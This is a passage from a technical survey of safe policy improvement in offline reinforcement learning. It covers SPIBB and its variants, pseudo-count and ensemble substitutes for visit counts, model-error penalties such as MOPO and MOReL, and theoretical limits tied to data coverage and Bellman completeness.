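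| Steps in the data | Corrected algorithm, Hoeffding | Corrected algorithm, Maurer–Pontil | Bound for both | DUIPI | Bound for DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

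SPIBB is missing because of the two million visits. Scholl and colleagues set the parameters so that the bounds would hold in at least 99% of runs. The bounds held in every run, which suggests that they are loose. For the corrected algorithm, the gap between the bound and the worst 1% of runs is always at least 8 points. More data doesn't raise the bound, because the margin is fixed in advance, but it lets the policy improve more within that margin. A tighter margin raises the bound but slows the improvement. With $\epsilon=0.005$, the bound rises to 25.5, and after a million steps the Hoeffding version reaches 30.9 instead of 32.1.

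DUIPI looks much better, with a bound that closely follows its performance once there are half a million steps. But the bound has a weaker justification, because the method assumes that action values are normally distributed, approximates how uncertainty spreads through the table, and ignores correlations between the estimates. The original method also sometimes chose actions that never appeared in the data, so Scholl and colleagues had to add a rule that sets the probability of unvisited actions to zero where possible, which is a visit threshold of one.

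When they tuned all the methods for performance instead, the ranking had little to do with which methods had safety proofs. Among the algorithms that restrict the policy, the best in both the mean and the worst 1% of runs was another new variant, which has no safety theorem and whose budget limits only increases in the probability of uncertain actions. The uncorrected Soft-SPIBB came next, slightly ahead of the corrected version, and the two original SPIBB algorithms came last. All the soft variants ran with $\delta=1$ in that comparison, and a bound with $\delta=1$ guarantees nothing, because it holds with probability at least zero. On Wet Chicken the corrected algorithm also used $\epsilon=1$, for which its theorem allows a loss of 800 when the largest possible loss is 80.

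### Cutting the requirement down

The $2^{|\mathcal X|}$ in SPIBB's bound allows for every action leading to every state, which can't happen in most environments. In the random MDPs, each action has four possible successors, so a designer who knew this could replace $2^{50}$ with $2^4$. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) gets most of this benefit without any knowledge of the successors.

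They break each transition into a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose an action can lead to states 1, 2, 3 or 4. In the transformed MDP, the first step decides between state 1 and "somewhere else". An auxiliary state then decides between state 2 and "somewhere else", and another between 3 and 4. The auxiliary states carry no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its return. The data transform in the same way: a recorded move to state 3 becomes a no, a no and a yes. Every row now has at most two entries, and $2^{|\mathcal X|}$ shrinks to $2^2$. The cost is a larger number of states, at most $|\mathcal X|^2|\mathcal A|$, but that number appears only in the union bound, inside the logarithm:

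$$N_\wedge=32\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\zeta(1-\gamma)}\right)^{2}\log\frac{8|\mathcal X|^2|\mathcal A|^2}{\delta}.$$

The transformed MDP is needed only for the proof, and SPIBB runs exactly as before with a smaller threshold. The required visit count now grows logarithmically with the number of states rather than linearly.

A second improvement uses the fact that a row with two entries describes a biased coin. Wienhöft and colleagues use the beta distribution, rather than a general inequality, to compute the width of the interval that contains the coin's bias with the required probability. The threshold has no closed formula, but a binary search finds it. The table compares the three thresholds on Wet Chicken, with the settings above, and on their hypothetical example, an MDP with four actions, $V_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.1$.

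| Visits required per pair | SPIBB | Two successors | Beta interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet Chicken, 25 states | 2.07 million | 1.18 million | about 0.87 million |
| Hypothetical MDP, 100 states | 100 million | 21 million | about 16 million |

At 100 states, the two-successor formula reduces the requirement by a factor of 4.8. Wienhöft and colleagues put the reduction at a factor of 10 for MDPs of about this size, but their own formulas don't support that. The advantage grows with the number of states, and at 1,000 states the first two figures would be about 900 million and 27 million. In very small problems with many actions, the original bound can still be better, as it is for the two-state robot.

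Wienhöft and colleagues say that these numbers remain infeasible in practice, so their experiments compare thresholds that give the same margin. They picked a small threshold for SPIBB, computed the very large margin that goes with it, and then ran SPIBB again with the smaller thresholds that their bounds give for that margin. They repeated this 1,000 times for each dataset size on the grid, Wet Chicken and a 376-state resource-gathering problem. On the grid, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as ordinary SPIBB. The experiments show that a tighter analysis makes SPIBB less conservative at an equal nominal guarantee, but that guarantee is vacuous at the thresholds used.

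*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) still calls the beta version the best known bound. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the guarantee requires substantial data for each pair and that users of SPIBB typically treat $N_\wedge$ as a tuning parameter.

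## Learned substitutes for visit counts

The delivery robot can visit the depot a hundred times because the depot is a single state. A helicopter's state consists of real numbers for position and velocity, so it almost never repeats exactly. Every visit count is then 0 or 1, and SPIBB with any threshold above 1 copies the baseline everywhere. To improve on the baseline, an algorithm has to treat experience in one state as evidence about others.

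The tabular proofs use the visit count to compute $e(s,a)$, an upper bound on the estimation error that holds for all state-action pairs at once with probability $1-\delta$. A substitute has to provide the same guarantee. If it overstates the error, the algorithm only misses some improvements. Understating the error is dangerous even if it happens rarely, because the algorithm picks the actions with the highest estimated values, and these tend to be overestimated. A substitute therefore needs to do more than be right on average or rank states correctly from best known to least known.

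### Counting neighbours

For their deep algorithm, SPIBB-DQN, Laroche and colleagues add up the recorded uses of the same action in nearby states, giving closer states more weight:

$$\tilde N(x,a)=\sum_{i\,:\,a_i=a}\max\big(0,\;1-d(x,x_i)\big),$$

where $d$ is the Euclidean distance. A transition from exactly the same state counts as one visit, and a transition from distance 0.5 as half a visit.

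The concentration inequalities behind $e(s,a)$ require samples from the distribution they describe, but a neighbour's transitions come from the neighbour's distribution. A proof would therefore need to bound how much the dynamics, or the action values, can change over a given distance, and add that bound to the error. More data would not remove this added term.

A smaller radius reduces this bias but soon leaves no neighbours. The helicopter's state has two positions between 0 and 1 and two velocities between −1 and 1, so a ball of radius 0.1 fills about 0.012% of the state space. If 10,000 transitions were spread evenly over that space and the nine actions, the average ball would contain 0.14 examples of any given action. The formula above uses a radius of 1, which equals the full width of the flying area.

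### SPIBB-DQN and the helicopter

Ordinary DQN trains its network towards the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a')$, so one overestimated action in the next state $x'$ is enough to inflate the target. SPIBB-DQN replaces the maximum with the value of what SPIBB would do in $x'$. Let $\mathfrak B$ be the set of actions whose pseudo-count in $x'$ is below $N_\wedge$. The target becomes

$$y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'\in\mathfrak B}\pi_b(a'\mid x')\,Q(x',a')+\gamma\Big(\sum_{a'\notin\mathfrak B}\pi_b(a'\mid x')\Big)\max_{a'\notin\mathfrak B}Q(x',a').$$

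In the four-action example from the previous section, the two rare actions contribute $0.1\times1+0.2\times4=0.9$. The best well-sampled action gets the remaining probability, 0.7, and contributes $0.7\times3=2.1$. The next state's value is therefore 3.0, whereas DQN would use 4. The doubtful value of 4 still enters the target, but only with the baseline's weight of 0.2.

In a finite MDP, these targets reproduce the tabular solution, and the safety theorem also covers a version that stores action values in a table without building a transition model. With a neural network, the fit is only approximate and $\mathfrak B$ is computed from pseudo-counts, so neither the equivalence nor the safety theorem applies.

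The test of SPIBB-DQN used a simulated helicopter that starts in one corner of a square with a random velocity. Its nine actions combine backward, zero or forward thrust in two directions, and noise disturbs its position and velocity at every step. The episode ends with a reward of −1 if the helicopter flies too fast. Leaving the square gives a reward between −1 and 10, depending on how close the helicopter is to the opposite corner. The baseline is a partly trained DQN with some randomness added to its choices. Training used $\gamma=0.9$, but the reported scores are undiscounted.

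With datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions, plain DQN scored well below the baseline on average, and its 10%-CVaR, the mean over the worst tenth of runs, was the worst possible. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on mean score with any threshold of 1 or more, and on 10%-CVaR with a threshold of 8 or more. No finite threshold would satisfy the tabular formula here.

The 300 runs in each setting consisted of 15 trainings on each of 20 datasets. An SPI guarantee concerns the chance of drawing a bad dataset, and 20 datasets are too few to estimate that chance well if bad ones are rare. Even if all 20 had led to improvements, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The repeated trainings did reveal a risk that is absent from the tabular theorem. On a single dataset, plain DQN produced very different policies depending on the random seed, whereas SPIBB-DQN was stable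 with a threshold of 4 or more. A guarantee for networks would therefore have to cover the seed as well as the data.

Nadjahi and colleagues put the Soft-SPIBB budget into the same network, with uncertainties computed from the same kind of pseudo-count. Their equivalence theorem requires "exact counts", and they acknowledge having no safety guarantee with function approximation. On the helicopter task, the soft version had a better mean and 10%-CVaR than SPIBB-DQN and was less sensitive to its setting. At their best settings, both algorithms had a 10%-CVaR above the baseline's mean.

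### When the baseline is also an estimate

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, and these are often unknown. Simão and his co-authors, in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace them in the tabular case with the observed frequency of each action in each state. They prove that this widens the margin by

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}},$$

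where $N$ is now the number of trajectories and the failure probability rises by $2\delta'$. No setting of the algorithm can shrink this term. In their random MDPs, with 50 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and the largest dataset of 2,000 trajectories, it comes to about 16 at $\delta'=0.05$, although no policy can earn more than 1. One step of the proof is also less secure than the rest. It applies the SPI guarantee to the estimated baseline as if that policy had collected the data, but the estimate was itself computed from the data.

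Action frequencies can't be counted when states are continuous, so they trained a neural network to predict the baseline's actions and also tried a clone built from pseudo-counts. Their helicopter experiment used 1,000 datasets per algorithm, which makes it much more informative about safety than the earlier ones. The true baseline scores 2.27 on average. The table gives the share of policies that beat this score and the score that all but the worst 1% of policies reached.

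| Method | Beat baseline, 3,000 transitions | Worst 1% below | Beat baseline, 10,000 transitions | Worst 1% below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 1.90 | 99.2% | 2.39 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.31 | 100.0% | 2.82 |
| SPIBB, neural clone | 58.2% | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural clone | 76.0% | 1.71 | 99.6% | 2.47 |
| Reward penalty | 0.6% | −0.99 | 87.6% | 0.23 |
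| Double-DQN | 0.1% | −1.00 | 7.6% | −1.00 |

With the smaller datasets, the neural clone averages only 1.47, so a policy that falls back on it is using something worse than the real baseline. The reward-penalty method subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{\tilde N}$ from each reward. Laroche and colleagues had found it useless on the helicopter for $\kappa$ between 0.001 and 0.1. Here, with $\kappa=1$ and 10,000 transitions, it averages 3.16, though some runs are still disastrous. The earlier failure was therefore probably due in part to the range of $\kappa$ they searched.

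These are strong results for pseudo-counts on a task with four state variables and smooth physics. However, the settings came from earlier trials on the same simulator, and someone with only a dataset can't run such trials.

### Density models and ensembles

Euclidean distance makes little sense for camera images. A density model, which assigns a probability to each observation, offers another way to count. Suppose the model gives a state probability $\rho$, and $\rho'$ after training on that state once more. If these were frequencies, they would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$ for some total $n$, and solving for the count gives

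$$\tilde N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

Bellemare and others proposed pseudo-counts from density models in 2016 to encourage exploration. The SPI proof would hold for these counts only if the model treated two images as similar only when actions have similar consequences in them, and its training doesn't ensure this. Errors also matter less in exploration, because an agent that mistakes a familiar state for a new one visits it, and the visit corrects the count. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't correct its counts this way. Simão and his co-authors write that exploration methods of this type were not robust enough for pessimism, which has to identify every uncertain state-action pair.

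Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Each network learns, on the states in the dataset, to cancel out a fixed random network, up to some noise. Where data are plentiful, the cancellation works and the outputs agree. Elsewhere they vary, and the variance gives a state uncertainty $\hat u(s)$. Dividing by the square root of the estimated baseline probability gives

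$$\hat u(s,a)=\frac{\hat u(s)}{\sqrt{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}}.$$

In a table with $\hat u(s)=c/\sqrt{n(s)}$, this equals $c/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, the usual count-based uncertainty. But the ensemble is never trained on rewards or transitions, so its variance measures how unfamiliar a state is and has no fixed relation to the error in any value estimate.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' algorithm, deep-SPIBB, uses learned uncertainty estimates in the Soft-SPIBB budget. They say that it lacks the tabular guarantee, but argue for it because a budget of zero makes the policy copy the estimated baseline, however bad the uncertainty estimates are. A method that subtracts uncertainty from the values doesn't fall back to the baseline in this way. As its penalty grows, its policy ends up favoring the states with the lowest estimated uncertainty, including those where the estimate is mistakenly low.

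The experiments fit this argument. The more flexible of two deep-SPIBB versions beat the penalty method on all ten datasets from two simple games. On Atari games with 1% of the usual data, deep-SPIBB scored two to four times as much as a clone of the baseline, while the penalty method never matched the clone. The Atari results have only three seeds per game, and deep-SPIBB scored about the same as CQL, a popular method that uses no explicit uncertainty estimate.

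One ablation by Brandfonbrener and colleagues casts doubt on how much the ensemble contributes. On the game Seaquest, using only $1/\sqrt{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}$, without the ensemble, did better than using an ensemble trained on states and actions together. They conclude that the state part either matters little in this game or is too poorly estimated to help.

Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus (2018), in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, had already built a method on the action probability alone. In a table, the standard error of an action value is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_s\,\beta(a\mid s)}$, where $N_s$ is the number of visits to the state. They therefore limit the ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\beta(a\mid s)$ to a fixed range, which prevents large relative increases for rare actions. Because the constraint omits $N_s$, it allows an action with probability 0.5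 to change as much in a state with two visits as in one with a million, although the standard error is about 700 times larger in the state with two visits. They derive the constraint for tables, and only experiments support its use with networks.

### A neighbour count with a theorem

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, do prove a bound for continuous states. Their algorithm stores the whole dataset. In a new state, it looks up the recorded states within radius $r$ and averages the returns that followed each action. It recommends an action only if at least $N_\wedge$ neighbours used it and its average return is no lower than the average over all neighbours. If no action qualifies, it defers to the person or policy already in charge, so it never needs the baseline's probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem limits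 the loss to

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log M+\log(1/\delta)}{2N_\wedge}}+3\epsilon_r.$$

Here $M$, the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover the densely sampled region, replaces the number of states, and $\epsilon_r$ is the most that an action value can change within one ball. SPIBB-DQN lacks this smoothness limit, but the limit is an assumption about the unknown environment that the data can't confirm. The stated guarantee may also be too strong. By the performance difference identity, a bias that recurs at every step should add up over the discounted steps, so one would expect $3\epsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$.

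The program also differs from the proof in other ways. The analysis uses only the first neighbour from each trajectory, to keep the returns independent, while the program uses all of them. The continuous version plans only one change ahead and assumes that the baseline takes over afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues applied it to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, with $N_\wedge=50$. It deferred more than 95% of the time and was the only method with a higher estimated value than the clinicians' decisions. The bound doesn't certify this result, because at 95% confidence and $N_\wedge=50$ its first term alone exceeds $V_{\max}$, the largest possible loss, for any discount factor above 0.83, even if a single ball covers all the dense data.

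### Penalties for model error

Another approach learns a model of the environment and trains the policy inside it, with lower rewards where the model may be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, state exactly what the penalty must satisfy. They call $u(s,a)$ an admissible error estimator if

$$d\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le u(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

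where $d$ can be the $\ell_1$ distance from the previous section. The proof then repeats the argument there, charging each simulated step for its error. With $\lambda=\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, it gives

$$J(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

This holds for neural networks as well as tables. The expectation is over states visited in the learned model, so we can compute it by simulation, and the only remaining difficulty lies in $u$.

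Suppose the robot's learned model predicts that crossing the bridge always succeeds, when the true probability is 0.1. The $\ell_1$ error is 1.8 and $\lambda$ is 18, so an admissible penalty is at least 32.4. Crossing then has a penalised return of at most $18-32.4=-14.4$, and the robot stays home. If $u$ is mistakenly zero, the penalised return is 18, so the robot crosses and gets a true return of about 9.5 instead of the baseline's 10.

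Yu and colleagues assume in their theory that an "oracle" supplies $u$, but say that their implementation uses heuristics. They train an ensemble of networks that each predict a next state and a variance, and compute the penalty from the predicted variance. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) also describes MOPO's bound on model error as an ensemble heuristic in practice.

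*MOReL* (2020), by Kidambi and others, uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. If the model is unreliable for a state-action pair, the simulated episode moves to a halt state with a very low reward. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the theory behind MOReL defines "unreliable" by a threshold on the total variation distance, which is half the $\ell_1$ distance. The implementation instead applies a tunable threshold to the largest disagreement between any two networks in an ensemble. Scholl and colleagues describe a tabular counterpart to MOReL, R-MIN, which gives every pair with too few visits the worst possible value.

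If one of the networks were the true environment, the largest disagreement between networks would bound the error of all the others. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL whose definition of known pairs is closer to the disagreement test. But a few networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the maximum difference between ensemble members a "conservative indicator". The maximum is more conservative than the average difference, but it can be far smaller than the error.

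Even in a tabular problem, the penalty that works best in practice can be far smaller than the one the theory requires. Laroche and colleagues calculated that their five-by-five grid would need a penalty of about $100/\sqrt N$, but $0.003/\sqrt N$ worked best. With a coefficient of 0.004, the penalty kept the agent from approaching the goal, and with 0.002 it made almost no difference.

### Disagreement measured against real error

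Three papers from 2026 measure how ensembles behave away from their training data. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. The networks predict an abstract encoding of the next camera image, so Khan and Šiljak trained a separate readout to convert the predictions into block positions. They then compared the networks' disagreement with the position error in pixels. One step ahead, under familiar conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56. Over long imagined sequences, disagreement ranked the errors at near chance level. The long-sequence result is more worrying for MOPO and MOReL, which apply their penalties inside imagined sequences.

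They then changed the physics during a run. On a slippery floor, the error rose to 2.79 times its normal value while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. By intervening on the inputs, they found that none of the three networks used the block's responses to earlier pushes, and they don't expect a more varied ensemble to help. The networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, but Khan and Šiljak reproduced this blind spot in the original model too. An SPI proof assumes that the environment stays the same, so it would not cover the slippery floor, though a deployed robot may meet one.

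Vakalis finds a similar limit in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026). Disagreement among five networks had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error when the actions came from a policy suited to the task. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. The error was measured on the encoded image, so the result doesn't directly show how far off the physical predictions were.

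*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable case. On simulated hopping robots with different amounts of friction, disagreement was 13 times larger for tasks outside the training range than for those inside it. On a running task with different target speeds, it was four times larger. A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which disagreement stays large outside the data. The results probably differ from the slippery-floor case because this method first summarises a batch of data from each task and feeds the summary to the ensemble, so a change in friction alters the networks' input.

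A 13-fold rise in average disagreement helps detect unfamiliar tasks, but MOPO's inequality requires the estimated error to be at least as large as the true error at every state-action pair. An estimator that always returned a hundredth of the true error would have a perfect rank correlation with it but would violate the inequality wherever the model was wrong.

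## Data coverage and the function class in offline learning

A large error at a state-action pair barely changes a policy's return if the policy almost never reaches that pair. Much of the theory of offline learning, meaning learning from a fixed dataset, therefore bounds average errors rather than the error at every pair. These bounds do not include visit counts or the number of states, but they depend on how well the data cover the policy and on assumptions about the function class $\mathcal F$, the set of value functions that the algorithm can choose from.

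### From errors on the data to errors in the return

Let $f$ be any function meant to approximate $Q^\pi$. Its Bellman error at a pair is $f-\mathcal T^\pi f$, the gap between $f$ and its own one-step lookahead. If $J_f(\pi)$ is the return that $f$ predicts from the start, the cancellation behind the performance difference identity also gives an identity that Jiang and Xie use throughout their survey:

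$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[f-\mathcal T^\pi f\big].$$

Suppose the delivery robot's policy is to cross the bridge and then idle forever, for a true return of 0. A network assigns a value of 18 to crossing and 20 to idling. Crossing has no Bellman error, because $18=0.9\times20$. Idling has an error of $20-18=2$. The policy's occupancy for idling is 0.9, so the predicted return is too high by $0.9\times2/0.1=18$.

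The data reveal errors only under their own distribution $\mu$. The coverage coefficient limits how much larger the errors can be under the policy:

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

If 1% of the recorded transitions are crossings and 1% are idle steps in the far district, the two ratios are $0.1/0.01=10$ and $0.9/0.01=90$, so $C_\pi=90$. If the data contain no idle steps there, $C_\pi$ is infinite. The average squared error under $d^\pi$ is at most $C_\pi$ times the average under $\mu$.

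The last ingredient is the size of the error under $\mu$. SPIBB's proof takes a union bound over sets of next states, while this one takes it over the functions in $\mathcal F$. Let $f$ be the function with the smallest estimated Bellman error on $n$ independent transitions. Under the two assumptions discussed below, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$|J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \lesssim\ \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

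The number of states no longer appears, but $\log|\mathcal F|$ can be just as large. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions, so $\log|\mathcal F|$ can reach about 22 million. With $V_{\max}=20$, $\gamma=0.9$, perfect coverage and a constant of 1, an error of at most 1 would then require about 900 billion transitions. Finer measures of complexity could lower this number, but Jiang and Xie report that they are hard to apply here because the training targets depend on earlier fits to the same data.

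Coverage can be much better than $C_\pi$ suggests if the class has structure. Suppose values are weighted sums of features $\phi(s,a)$, and Bellman errors are too. Then the coefficient

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi],\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E_\mu[\phi\phi^\top],$$

can replace $C_\pi$. If half the data have features $(1,0)$ and half have $(0,1)$, a policy that only visits unseen pairs with features $(0.6,0.8)$ has an infinite $C_\pi$ but a coefficient of 2.

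### Why the class must contain its own updates

The two assumptions are realizability and Bellman completeness:

$$Q^\pi\in\mathcal F,\qquad\qquad \mathcal T^\pi f\in\mathcal F\ \text{ for every } f\in\mathcal F.$$

Completeness makes it possible to estimate Bellman errors. The lookahead $\mathcal T^\pi f$ averages over next states, but each record contains only one next state. Minimising the average of $(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi))^2$ therefore penalises the randomness of the next state as well as the Bellman error. Here $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the policy's actions in $s'$.

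For example, suppose a state leads with equal probability to A, where the reward is 20, or to B, where the reward is 0, and the episode ends after either. The data contain equally many transitions from each of the three states, and $\gamma=0.9$. Minimising the squared difference between each state's value and its sampled target gives A a value of 17.1 and B a value of 2.9, even with infinite data, because bringing these two values closer makes the first state's target less variable.

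The algorithm corrects for that variability by subtracting an estimate of it, which is the smallest squared error that any function in $\mathcal F$ achieves when predicting the same targets. The best possible predictor is $\mathcal T^\pi f$, so the correction is right if $\mathcal F$ contains it.

Enlarging a class can break completeness, as in the two-state problem, and restoring it may require adding infinitely many functions. For the robot's baseline at the depot, a value function is one number and the update is $f\mapsto 1+0.9f$. The class containing only the true value, 10, is complete, but if 0 is added, completeness also requires the infinite sequence 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. A designer with a list of candidate MDPs can make the class approximately complete by adding all the updates for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, as Jiang and Xie explain.

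### Good features and an exponential amount of data

In ordinary regression, realizability and data that cover every feature direction are enough. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that they aren't enough in offline reinforcement learning, even when the features represent the values of all policies exactly.

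Their environment has $H$ levels, one per time step. Each level has $m=d/2$ ordinary states and one special state, where $d$ is the number of features. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the special state in the next level, and the second leads to the matching ordinary state there. The special state always leads to the next special state. Each ordinary state-action pair has its own feature, and the special state's feature vector is the sum of the $m$ vectors for the first action, divided by $\sqrt m$.

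By linearity, if the first action has value $q$ in every ordinary state, the special state has value $m\cdot q/\sqrt m=\sqrt m\,q$. Since $q$ is also the value of the special state one level later, the value grows by a factor of $\sqrt m$ with each level back from the end. Small rewards in the special states make these values consistent. The data contain no special states, but they contain every ordinary pair equally often, which is the best possible coverage of the features.

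The only informative rewards in the data are at the last level, where each is +1 or −1 with an average of either 0 or $m^{-H/2}$. The return from the first special state is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Every algorithm needs on the order of $m^H$ last-level rewards to tell the two cases apart, whichever policy it evaluates. With 8 features and 20 levels, the nonzero average is about one in a million, and the algorithm needs about $10^{12}$ transitions.

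Completeness rules out the example because, although the true values satisfy the special state's Bellman equation, other weightings of the same features have updates that no weighting can represent. Data close to the evaluated policy also help. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error that includes the product of the mismatch factors at each level. Over 20 levels, factors of 1.1 multiply to 6.7 and factors of 2 to about a million. They also note that no hardness result as strong as the example's can hold when a single policy collected the data, because evaluating that policy is easy. In safe improvement, it is therefore harder to estimate the new policy's return than the baseline's.

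### Covering every reachable state

The special states never appear in Wang and colleagues' data, so $C_\pi$ is infinite there. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that realizability is still insufficient when $C_\pi$ is at most 16 for every policy and $\mathcal F$ contains only two functions.

The agent's only real decision is whether to go to a state W, which has a known reward, or to a random member of a hidden subset of many middle states. The data also includes the middle states outside this subset, which the agent cannot reach. Reachable middle states lead to X, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or to Y, which gives 0. Unreachable ones lead to Z or Y. There are two possible worlds.

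| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable one leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable one leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better first choice | W | middle states |

In both worlds, 1/8 of the recorded transitions from middle states end in X, 3/8 in Z and 1/2 in Y. The reward at Z would identify the world, but the data contain no transitions from Z, and coverage doesn't require any because no policy can reach Z. To tell the worlds apart, the learner therefore has to see the same middle state more than once. Two visits to one state both end in X with probability 1/32 in World A and 1/16 in World B. Repeats are rare when there are many states, so the amount of data needed again grows with the number of states.

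Foster and colleagues prove that the required data grow at least with the cube root of the number of states. This bound is weak for problems of moderate size. With a trillion states, their proof rules out success only for datasets of up to about 500 transitions. But black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels give $2^{10{,}000}$ states, whose cube root is about $10^{1003}$. The hidden subset has no pattern in this construction, so a network that could recognise reachable states by their appearance would avoid the difficulty.

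Completeness also fails here. Updating World A's value function with World B's dynamics gives reachable middle states three times the value of unreachable ones, so a complete class needs a separate function for every possible set of reachable middle states. With 100 middle states, of which 25 are reachable, there are about $2.4\times10^{23}$ such sets. Requiring completeness would therefore remove the number of states from the coverage problem, but $\log|\mathcal F|$ would depend on it instead.

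Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for data from a mixture of policies, and ask whether whole trajectories would help more than separate transitions. Che's 2025 tutorial lists a 2024 answer to that question, along with other combinations for linear function classes. "Enough" data means an amount that grows polynomially with the numbers of features, steps and actions, and with the desired accuracy.

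| What the features represent | What the data cover | Form of the data | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of all policies | All feature directions | Any | No |
| Values of all policies | All policies | Separate transitions | No |
| Values of all policies | All policies | Whole trajectories | Yes (2024) |
| Complete class | All policies | Any | Yes |
| Complete class, linear deterministic rewards | One good policy | Any | Yes (2024) |
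| Value of one policy | That policy | Whole trajectories | No (2024) |

### Pessimism over whole functions

Covering all policies is too much to ask of a baseline's data. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, need coverage only of the policy they compare against. For each candidate policy $\pi$, they keep every function in $\mathcal F$ whose estimated Bellman error is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. They call this set the version space $\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}$. The candidate's score is the lowest return that any function in the set predicts, and the algorithm chooses

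$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}} f(s_0,\pi).$$

If the robot's data contain crossings but no steps in the far district, a function that assigns a value of 0 to both the far district and the crossing is consistent with the data. Crossing then scores 0, and the robot stays at the depot. Once the data establish that serving orders in the far district is worth 20, crossing scores 18. This method applies pessimism once, at the starting state, and requires a single function to fit all the data, whereas MOPO and the ensemble methods subtract a penalty at every state-action pair.

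If each policy's version space contains its $Q^\pi$, then any comparison policy earns at most the highest return predicted in its version space. The chosen policy earns at least its score, which is at least the comparison policy's score. So the chosen policy falls short of the comparison policy by at most the gap between the highest and lowest predictions for the latter, and good coverage of the comparison policy makes this gap small.

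When the baseline $\pi_b$ collected the data, its coverage coefficient is 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constants,

$$J(\pi_b)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}+\varepsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies and the last two quantities are the squared errors in realizability and completeness. This is an SPI guarantee without visit counts. Jiang and Xie's version needs completeness only for the comparison policy, with realizability for all the others.

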